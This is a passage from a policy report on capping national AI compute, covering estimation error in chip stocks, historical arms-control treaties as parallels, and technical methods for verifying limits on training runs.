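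The uncertainty about China's compute shows how large such errors could be. The smuggling estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports of chips diverted on the way to legitimate buyers, and adjusts for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The medians are reasonably close, at about 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press discover between 10% and 80% of it.

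On this range alone, China's true total could be anywhere from about 20% below the central estimate to almost 50% above it. The same margin of error would put the imaginary laggard's total between 0.8 and 1.5 million H100e, so a 10:1 ratio would allow the leader between 8 and 15 million. Depending on which estimate the negotiators accepted, the leader would have to scrap 2 million H100e or could add 5 million.

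Part of the disagreement is about what to count, which better intelligence wouldn't settle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of about 2.7 million H100e that includes Western cloud computing rented by Chinese companies. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI industry seems to need, came to 2.8 million. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a total of about 2 million, excluding rented capacity abroad. At a 10:1 ratio, using 2.7 million instead of 2 million would allow the United States 7 million more H100e. If a treaty counted rented chips toward China's total, it would have to subtract them from the host country's total to avoid counting them twice.

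Production estimates have the same problem. Rhodium Group cites one estimate of Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 chips and another at 700,000 or more. If the United States were allowed to make ten times as many chips as China, its quota would be 2 million under the first estimate and at least 7 million under the second.

Under the H200 rule, the error passes in the other direction, from the American total to the Chinese allowance. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales, while *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the maximum at 1 million. Both estimates apply the same 50% rule, so most of the difference presumably comes from their forecasts of how many H200s American customers will buy.

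Small errors matter even more when a ratio decides how many chips a country may import, because the permitted imports are the difference between two much larger numbers. In the earlier example, the leader has 16 million H100e, so at 10:1 the laggard may have 1.6 million. If inspectors think the laggard has 1.3 million, it may import another 300,000. (This ignores the small effect of sales on the leader's own stock.) If it really has 1.4 million, it should be allowed only 200,000. Missing 7% of the laggard's stock would therefore lead the leader to approve 50% too many chips.

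An error in the estimated ratio can reverse the outcome of an on-off rule. Moolenaar's threshold of 10:1 would stop all sales at the low end of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range (9:1) and allow them at the high end (12:1). Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that a wrong yearly estimate would commit the United States to the wrong policy for a whole year. The consequences would last even longer, because if 20% of the remaining chips were retired each year, about a third of those sold by mistake would still be running five years later.

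They suggest deciding in advance which error would be worse and choosing the ratio accordingly. If the laggard could have almost 50% more compute than the central estimate, a leader that wanted to be fairly sure of a true 10:1 advantage would need a measured ratio of nearly 15:1. The laggard would see this as a much stricter limit, and would be right if the central estimate was accurate.

### Headroom

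If one country has 10 million H100e installed and another has 1 million, headroom of 50% lets them grow to 15 million and 1.5 million. The ratio stays at 10:1, but the absolute gap widens from 9 million to 13.5 million. If each country may instead add 2 million, they end up with 12 million and 3 million, so the gap stays at 9 million and the ratio falls to 4:1. Negotiators can describe either rule as treating both sides alike.

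At its present output, the leader reaches its limit of 15 million H100e in about ten months, while the laggard takes almost two years to reach its limit of 1.5 million. After one year, the leader has 15 million and the laggard 1.3 million, so the leader's advantage is 11.5:1, which is higher than when they signed. It returns to 10:1 only when the laggard reaches its limit.

If each side may add 2 million H100e, the leader reaches its limit in four months. The laggard never reaches its limit of 3 million, because its output of 500,000 a year can't sustain more than 2.5 million. After five years the ratio is about 6:1 instead of 4:1. The laggard would have to make at least 600,000 a year to sustain 3 million, and more than that to get there in a reasonable time.

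A treaty with 50% headroom would be close to a freeze by the end of its first year, at least for a country whose industry was growing at the recent world average. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a country would use up the headroom in four and a half months. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, it would take about five months.

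The effect is very different if the limits rise every year. If they rise by 50% a year, after five years they are 76 million and 7.6 million H100e, a gap of 68 million. But at its present output the leader would have only about 30 million by then, so the limit would restrict it only in the first year. If the limits instead rise by 2 million a year, after five years they are 20 million and 11 million, a ratio of 1.8:1. The treaty would have to specify whether the headroom is a single allowance or an annual one, because "50% above present levels" and "50% a year" soon produce very different limits.

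On production, headroom of 50% leads to almost the same ratio of stocks as a freeze. The leader makes 12 million H100e a year and the laggard 750,000, which is still 16:1, so the leader's advantage in stocks still rises to about 15:1 in five years. Both stocks are larger than under a freeze, at 44 million and 2.9 million H100e. Allowing each country to make 2 million more a year changes the ratio much more. The laggard could make 2.5 million a year, five times as much as now, and the ratio of stocks would fall to 4.2:1. But to do that, the laggard would need to build four new factories for every one it has.

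If the cap limits training runs, 50% headroom for each side keeps the ratio between their largest runs at 10:1. Giving each side an extra 10^27 FLOP instead would raise the leader's limit by about 30% and almost quadruple the laggard's. The laggard could use this allowance soon after signing, because it already has enough chips. A 100-day run at its new limit of 1.3×10^27 FLOP would take about 39% of them.

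### Other retirement rates

All the projections so far assume that 20% of chips retire each year. Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely:

- Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from a technology policy center at Princeton University, puts their useful life at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thinks that heavily used chips last three years at most.
- SpaceDaily carries an agency report that a Meta study found an annual failure rate of 9%. Failures alone would then give an average life of about 11 years. The investor Michael Burry nevertheless puts the realistic lifespan at two or three years.
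- The three largest cloud companies had settled on about six years in their accounts by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE, although they chose that figure before the main boom in AI spending.
- The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still in full use.

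The shortest estimates are hard to reconcile with the last of these, even allowing for Amazon and Google's interest in saying that their hardware lasts. A range of 10% to 33% a year, or an average life of three to ten years, seems wide enough for a test. The figures below are in millions of H100e, again with the leader first.

| Retirement rate | Production freeze: stocks after five years | Common ceiling of 1 million a year: stocks after five years | Yearly output that a frozen stock allows |
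|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 and 2.6 (15:1) | 10 and 4.7 (2.1:1) | 1 and 0.1 |
| 20% | 30 and 2.0 (15:1) | 6.6 and 3.7 (1.8:1) | 2 and 0.2 |
| 33% | 22 and 1.4 (15:1) | 3.9 and 2.7 (1.4:1) | 3.3 and 0.33 |

Under a production freeze, the retirement rate changes the size of both stocks but hardly affects the ratio between them. The retirement rate matters more under a common ceiling. If only 10% of chips retire, a ceiling that cuts the leader's output by seven-eighths doesn't shrink its stock, because the 1 million H100e it may still make replace exactly what it loses. The leader would still lose its advantage eventually, but only because the laggard's stock would grow.

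The ratio changes a great deal if the two countries retire chips at different rates, which they might well do. Where power is limited, a newer chip can earn several times as much as an older one from the same electricity, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). A leader with plenty of new chips and too little power would therefore replace its old chips sooner than a laggard with few new ones.

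Suppose production is frozen at 8 million H100e a year for the leader and 500,000 for the laggard, and the leader retires 20% of its stock each year while the laggard retires only 10%. The stocks then move towards 40 million and 5 million H100e, a ratio of 8:1 instead of 16:1. The leader's advantage first rises to almost 12:1 in the third year, and it doesn't fall below 10:1 until about the eleventh. If the laggard instead retired a third of its chips each year, perhaps because it had to run them harder, the ratio would move towards 27:1.

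A fixed ratio of output therefore produces the intended ratio of stocks only if chips last equally long in both countries. Negotiators could adjust the quotas to correct for a known difference. For example, if the laggard's chips lasted twice as long, the output ratio would have to be 20:1 to bring the stocks to 10:1. But each country decides when to retire its own chips, so the correction could soon be wrong.

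## What happened when arms treaties limited tests, arsenals and production?

States have never agreed to cap compute, but they have capped warships, missiles and nuclear tests, and tried to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Each time, they limited one quantity and left related ones unrestricted.

| Agreement | What it limits | What it leaves free | Closest compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
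| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Total battleship tonnage and the size of each ship | Number of cruisers | Fixed ratio of installed compute |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Number of missile launchers | Warheads per missile | Freeze on the number of chips |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (signed 1974) | Explosive power of each nuclear test | Number of tests | Limit on each training run |
| Fissile material cut-off treaty (proposed) | New material for nuclear weapons | Existing stocks, in most versions | Stop to chip production |

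### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for large battle fleets that they would have struggled to pay for or didn't want to pay for. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy to limit capital ships, meaning warships of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. (Aircraft carriers had separate limits.) The treaty text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), has three main rules:

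- The United States and the British Empire may each have 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy may have 175,000 tons each.
- No new capital ship may exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.
- With a few exceptions, nobody may start building a capital ship until November 1931. After that, new ships may replace those that are 20 years old.

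The totals applied to the fleets that would exist after these replacements. At first Britain kept 580,450 tons, the United States 500,650 and Japan 301,320. Britain also kept the *Hood*, although at 41,200 tons it was well over the limit for a single ship. The negotiators could therefore agree on a long-term ratio without requiring every fleet to match it immediately.

No inspectors checked compliance with the naval treaties. Each country told the others the size of every new capital ship and carrier and the date when work on it began. Otherwise, countries relied on naval attachés and other intelligence sources, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of interwar treaties. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers turned out to be over their 10,000-ton limit, some by more than a tenth, so the study was too generous in concluding that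 the signatories appeared to have honoured the treaties.

The same study found that the treaties with the most inspection, such as the one imposed on Germany at Versailles, also had the most violations. It attributed this to whether a country had negotiated the terms or had them forced on it. The victors had more reason to send inspectors to a country they expected to cheat, so the correlation doesn't show that inspection is useless.

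The naval powers then competed in cruisers, which were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but had no limit on their total. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) traces this gap to a dispute over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. In 1923 Japan began building four 10,000-ton cruisers, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The US Congress authorised eight the following year.

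Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, uses the cruisers as evidence that arms control usually just shifts competition elsewhere. He notes that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships. But the treaty probably wasn't the only cause of the shift to cruisers. Fanning points out that the US Navy had wanted 10,000-ton cruisers even before the conference, because a British class of nearly that size had impressed its officers during the war. The shift was also only partial, since present-day historians generally agree that the naval treaties reduced defence spending, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

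A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927. Limits on total cruiser tonnage did not come until the London Naval Treaty of 1930, eight years after the Washington Naval Treaty. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the limits for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan.

Japan accepted a lower limit in 1922 because it expected to lose a building race. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, told colleagues that the ratio would restrain two much stronger countries, as Costlow recounts. By the 1930s, many Japanese saw the ratio as a symbol of Western dominance. Japan demanded a common ceiling instead, and when Britain and the United States refused, its delegates walked out of the talks in January 1936. The 1922 limits expired at the end of that year. It is hard to say how much the ratio itself was to blame, because by then Japan had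 also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations.

### SALT I and SALT II

The Interim Agreement of 1972, reached in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a tube on a submarine.

The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet silos. The United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet launchers, or about 1.4 Soviet launchers for every American one.

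The United States had reasons to accept the smaller number. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, explains that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union had been adding them. The United States was instead fitting its missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. This would take its Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without any new silos. The freeze stopped the rapid Soviet build-up of launchers but did not limit the main American programme, which was adding warheads to existing missiles.

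Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's checks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellites can photograph silos but can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. Mobile missiles would also have been hard to count, which is why the United States wanted to ban them, according to a commentary hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Soviet Union replied that neither side had any, so a freeze shouldn't apply to them. The agreement left mobile missiles out, and the United States could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

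SALT II, signed in 1979, replaced the unequal freeze with equal ceilings. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, with a lower ceiling for those with multiple warheads. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) already has separate articles for the overall limit and for multiple warheads, but by 1979 both countries had added thousands of warheads. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both sides largely kept to it for several years.

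### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the estimated yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and left a blank for the number, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet participant's recollections. Soviet agencies had wanted to keep a few tests of 500 kilotons and one or two of over a megaton. Nixon and Brezhnev settled on a figure after Nixon arrived in Moscow.

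The two countries signed the treaty in July 1974, and in 1976 each said it would observe the limit while ratification was pending. They then spent years arguing about whether the Soviet Union was complying. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* (1988) of its study on test monitoring explains why the yields were hard to measure.

1. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the earth, and larger explosions send stronger waves. Seismologists estimate the yield from the strength of the waves.
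2. They had worked out this relationship mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy.
3. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and carries the waves better. Unless analysts corrected for this, a Soviet test looked much larger than it was.
4. Even after a correction, the US government put its uncertainty at a factor of two. A test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

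Statistical studies found that Soviet nuclear tests were consistent with compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, although the Reagan administration concluded that a number of them were a "likely violation". About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method, but so did about as many American tests when measured by the same methods. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests will appear too large.

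The Office of Technology Assessment also argued that a cheater couldn't safely exploit random error. The cheater wouldn't know in advance whether a test would look smaller or larger than it was, and each further violation would raise the chance that one of them would be clearly recognizable as a violation.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site, preferably by lowering a cable into a hole beside the bomb and timing how fast the shock wave crushed it. This method is accurate to within a factor of about 1.3, but it requires foreign staff at every test. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could be about as accurate if both sides first set off a few explosions of known size to calibrate the Soviet site.

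Joint experiments eventually helped settle the dispute, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, with additional measurements for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

The 150-kiloton limit didn't stop either country from developing new types of warheads, because they could do any number of smaller tests. Both countries had considered using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which could have been a loophole, so a companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful explosions. It also limited a group of explosions set off together to 1,500 kilotons in total.

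### The fissile material cut-off talks

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile materials. Reaching Critical Will's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* describes how the UN General Assembly recommended negotiating a verifiable ban on producing them for weapons in December 1993. Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon then asked members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, what the treaty should cover. The main dispute was over whether to include existing stocks, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023).

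The conference agreed in 1995 to negotiate under the Shannon Mandate, which left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks of fissile material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* explains that the mandate doesn't prevent states from raising these stocks in the talks. It also describes a draft treaty under which states would shut down their production plants and dismantle them when feasible. The International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor any material beyond the states' military needs.

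Pakistan became the main opponent of talks on a ban that covered only production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) reports that Pakistan objected because India had a larger stock, and because the United States and other suppliers had lifted nuclear trade restrictions for India but not for Pakistan. A Pakistani delegate quoted by Aaj News argued that the major nuclear powers could keep making weapons from their stockpiles after a ban.

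Besides existing stocks, Dawn's *Pakistan unlikely to drop opposition to FMCT talks* lists other problems, including disagreements over verification and definitions, and a period when the United States withdrew its support for the 1995 terms. Formal negotiations hadn't begun by 2014. The case shows how a production limit can fail before states sign it, but not where competition would move if they signed.

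### How well the parallels fit a training-run limit

A limit on training runs looks most like the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, since both cap the size of each event but not the number of events. The Soviet Union conducted more than 200 tests in 13 years, which suggests that AI developers would also carry out many runs under a cap. On the model of the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, exceptions for medical AI or self-driving cars would need their own limits, and linked runs would need a combined limit.

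The comparison with nuclear tests overstates how easy it would be to detect a training run. A seismic station in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. A training run produces no seismic signal, so outsiders would usually have much less evidence.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a test limit that seismologists could already monitor well, such as 10 kilotons, and lowering it as they gained experience. This approach would be riskier for AI because developers could train models up to the high initial limit while inspectors were learning, and those models would still exist after the limit fell. Better algorithms would also make each permitted run more useful, whereas a 150-kiloton limit allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974.

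### How well they fit a limit on installed compute

SALT I shows the weakness of limiting the number of machines rather than their capability. The United States roughly doubled its Minuteman warheads under a freeze on launchers. As chips improve, a freeze on their number would allow a similar gain in computing power about every two years.

The cruiser race is a warning about proposals that limit the size of clusters but not their number. The naval powers took eight years to add limits on cruiser totals. An AI treaty couldn't wait that long, because the world's compute has recently been doubling about every nine months.

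Katō's reasoning might appeal to a Chinese negotiator. A freeze on installed compute would hold the American advantage at about 7:1, while current production would push it much higher. But Japan came to find even 5:3 humiliating, so China might not accept 7:1 for long, especially once its own chip industry improved.

The Washington treaty barred countries from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to become warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. This was a sensible rule because fitting guns takes time and is visible. A similar rule for civilian AI chips is harder to write because an operator can switch many of them from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. A limit on installed chips would therefore have to count civilian chips too, or inspectors would have to monitor how operators use them.

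### How well they fit a limit on chip production

Pakistan's objection would also apply to any country with few chips, but it would weaken over time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a production ban would leave the gap between India and Pakistan almost unchanged. If chip production stopped and 20% of the remaining chips were retired each year, the gap between the imaginary leader and laggard would shrink from 9 million H100e to about 2.9 million in five years. But the laggard might care more about the ratio, which would stay at 10:1.

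A treaty is harder to run when the equipment it limits is replaced often. Under the Washington treaty, a battleship was expected to last 20 years, longer than the treaty's limits were in force. Over the same period, a country would replace its chips about three times, and inspectors would have to check both the new chips and the disposal of the old ones. A country could also rearm faster with chips than with battleships. Battleships took roughly three years to build, judging by how long before an old ship's retirement the treaty let countries start its replacement. The leader's chip factories could add 80% to its present stock in one year.

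The largest difference may be economic. Battleships cost governments money and earned them none. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, economic self-interest did at least as much as the desire for peace to bring about naval limits. AI chips earn money for the companies that make and use them, so finance ministries would probably oppose a limit on them, though they had good reason to support the naval limits in 1922.

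## Can inspectors tell that no training run exceeded the limit?

To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors must confirm that the chips they know about did only permitted work, even in data centers that also serve customers. Operators will want to keep inspectors from seeing their model weights (the learned parameters), algorithms and users' data, and neither the inspecting country nor the inspected one will trust equipment built by the other.

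Published assessments disagree about how soon inspectors could do this kind of verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, says that inspectors could, now or in the near future, verify the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that nobody could verify rules on data-center computation today, but that about five years of serious effort would make it possible. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train across many small data centers, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of chips for secret work.

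### How exact the accounts must be

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. For known data centers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting:

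1. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips run.
2. Inspectors check a sample of the entries.
3. They subtract the chip-hours of the confirmed jobs from the chip-hours available.
4. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the operator has complied.

Inspectors can also estimate a run's FLOP both from the model and its data and from the chips and their running time, then check whether the two estimates agree. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses this approach for the EU's AI Act. For example, a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation need 35 days for a declared run of 1.2×10^24 FLOP. If they were busy for 70 days, half of their work is unexplained.

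How much unexplained work inspectors can tolerate depends on the limit and the size of the country's stock. The table shows what share of a year's compute would be enough for one run at the limit.

| Limit on one run | Share of the leader's yearly compute | Share of the laggard's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.0008% | 0.008% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.8% | 8% |

Audits of how companies divide their compute are unlikely to be this exact. Under Larsen and Dean's basic procedure, a company might report every two weeks, estimating its own error rate and describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as something other than capabilities research. They don't think this procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures they could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat,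 but they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

If the 6% refers to total compute, it would be tolerable for a cap on research. A company that reported using 15% of its compute for research might really be using 21%. Under the assumptions used earlier to reconstruct Larsen and Dean's estimate, this would shorten the delay to an intelligence explosion from about 13 months to 9. But 6% of the leader's yearly compute is enough for seven training runs of 10^27 FLOP. The same accuracy would just about rule out one such run by the laggard. For a limit as low as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, accounting alone could not work in either country, and inspectors would have to find out what each group of chips is doing.

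### Why training is hard to recognise

Training and inference use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. The main difference is that training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation use inference to produce training data, so a data center that only runs inference may be supplying a training run elsewhere.

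Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from inference using outside measurements such as power use when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the difference. Readings from the chip itself are even less reliable because its owner can falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores getting around this by giving the chip test calculations and inferring from its timing and memory how busy it is. That would help with compute accounting, but knowing that a chip is busy does not show whether it is doing training or inference.

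A developer might also split a large job into smaller ones to stay under a threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic about detecting this, but they rely on what a cloud provider can see of its customers' jobs. A government that owns the data center would have no independent provider watching it.

Access to the code would help, but inspectors would still need a way to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training a model. No test can classify every program correctly. Plan A proposes a list of approved models and inference programs, so that inspectors only have to check that the chips ran something on the list. This should work well for data centers that serve customers, but it would be much more awkward for researchers, who change their code every day.

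### Recomputing a sample of the work

The most direct check is to rerun some of the declared jobs. The operator keeps the program, inputs and outputs for each job, and inspectors pick jobs at random to repeat on a separate computer. If the results don't match, either the record is false or an error occurred.

Random sampling lets inspectors check the records with little compute. Suppose each record may cover at most 10^18 FLOP, which is far more than an ordinary chatbot answer needs. To disguise a training run of 10^24 FLOP, an operator would need at least a million false records. If inspectors checked one record in 10,000, they would expect to pick about 100 of the false ones, and the chance of missing them all would be negligible. The rechecking would take about 0.01% of the data center's compute, or perhaps ten times that if the computer used for rechecking were much less efficient.

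However, the results have to be reproducible. Chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Operators can fix the order, but this slows training. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already fix the order in their production training runs, and Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5%. Inspectors could instead accept small differences, but then an operator might be able to hide a little information in them.

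Deciding who builds the second computer is harder. If the inspectors build it, they can be sure what it runs, but the operator has to load its secrets into a rival's machine. Physical isolation might limit any hidden leak to around a kilobit per second. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of text describing a new algorithm would take less than half a minute.

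If the operator builds the computer, the operator's secrets are safer, but inspectors can't see what program it runs. They can still measure how much data and compute each result required. Reproducing a chatbot's answer takes a fixed model and at most a few megabytes of text. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much text, and far more compute. A strict cap on data and compute for each result might therefore separate inference from training without anyone reading the code. The idea looks promising but is very new.

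Scher and Thiergart would prefer a data center that both sides trust, and call for work on one to begin early. They acknowledge that this is demanding. Inspectors from each country would have to satisfy themselves that the other country had not tampered with the chips, the software or the building.

### Recording network traffic

Sampling only works if the operator can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors want. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every link between a data center and the outside world. It handles each packet of data as follows:

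1. The device overwrites parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and evens out the timing.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents. This is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change, and from which nobody can work back to the data.
3. The inspectors receive the hash, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which checks them and reports only the result.

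Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, which passively divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. But they still have to trust the physical security, because a single cable that bypassed the device would defeat it.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months using fairly cheap parts. They designed it for data centers with 100,000 chips or more. The operator would also have to store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement required.

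The device is meant to make it infeasible to get a model trained in a forbidden run out of the building unnoticed, but it doesn't stop anyone from starting the run. That restriction is useful against a company that wants to sell its model, but less useful against a government that is content to use the model inside the same data center. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further taps between the chips, which would record the training traffic itself.

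*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how such taps could fit into a complete verification system. The system is meant to identify every pass of data through a model and the hardware that did it. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%, and operators should be able to add it to existing data centers within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the system to test whether these targets are realistic.

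### Bandwidth limits between racks

Instead of trying to recognise large training runs, inspectors could also make them impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips in different racks (cabinets of servers) have to exchange a lot of data during training, but much less when they answer text questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. They think developers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

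Plan A would remove the fast network that connects the racks. That isn't enough by itself, because the ordinary network that carries prompts and answers is also fast. Very roughly, it can move 1 terabyte per second for each rack, compared with 4 on the fast network. A rack serving text needs only a few megabytes per second, so limiting each rack to around 10 megabytes per second might be acceptable.

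Suppose the racks have to exchange an update to a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the update is 1 terabyte, which takes one second to send at the original speed and about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second.

Training would not necessarily become 100,000 times slower, because developers already have methods that need far less communication. A crude extrapolation from a model with 72 billion parameters suggests that these methods could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. But that model was trained on only 20 groups of chips, and a frontier run under the limit would need thousands, so the real slowdown could be much larger. Hardly any experiments have tested these methods at that scale.

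The limit would also be a problem for video and for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because both need much more bandwidth than text. A limit high enough for them would make training easier too, while a lower one would effectively ban some popular uses of AI.

### Memory wipes

A bandwidth limit would work better if operators regularly had to erase the racks' memory. They would then reload only approved models, so any progress on a secret training run would be lost unless someone had already sent it out. One way for inspectors to check the erasure is to fill the memory with data that the operator can't quickly recreate, then demand random pieces of it within a short time.

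Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's work on memory wipes, network taps, power analysis and recomputation. In its initial test, a provable wipe of a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. This is far too slow, because if a full update takes 28 hours to send, a rack would need wiping after every day of computing, if not more often, for the wipes to be much use. It would then spend about half its time being wiped.

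One of Plan A's designers has suggested keeping the storage drives outside the racks. Going by the test figures, that would cut a wipe to about 43 minutes, or 3% of each day if wipes were daily. That loss of time would be bearable, but someone still has to show that the faster version works.

### Security features on the chip

Many AI chips already include features that can help with verification. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip is using it and lets the chip issue a signed statement about the software it is running. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip does.

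Inspectors have to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the secret keys inside it. Chinese inspectors might reasonably worry that Nvidia would help an American operator forge the statements. Researchers have also broken confidential computing several times. Baker and colleagues warn that countries may have to replace insecure chips, which would be extremely expensive if they had to replace most of the existing stock.

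Another option is to put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks its work. This design is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The second processor could have an open design that both countries inspect. It could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That time has passed, and there is little public sign of a finished device.

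### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to show that an answer came from an approved model without showing anyone the model. In a test on very small models, however, proving one output token took over a million times as long as generating it.

Proving all of a data center's work would therefore take far too much compute, but inspectors need proofs only for samples. If a proof takes a million times as much compute as the original computation, an operator that sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs can prove one token in every billion. On average, a check would catch a false token only after the operator had produced about a billion of them, or a few gigabytes of hidden data.

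This calculation was too optimistic. One of Plan A's designers pointed out that, according to experts, a proof must also cover every earlier token in the conversation, which would typically multiply the computation required by another 10,000. The operator could avoid that by committing to its intermediate results in advance and proving only the last step. But intermediate results are much larger than a token, so tens of terabytes of data could slip through instead of gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model takes up only about 1 terabyte, so a sampling rate that seemed very safe might not be safe.

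Proofs about training are a separate problem. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the design of the model and its starting parameters.
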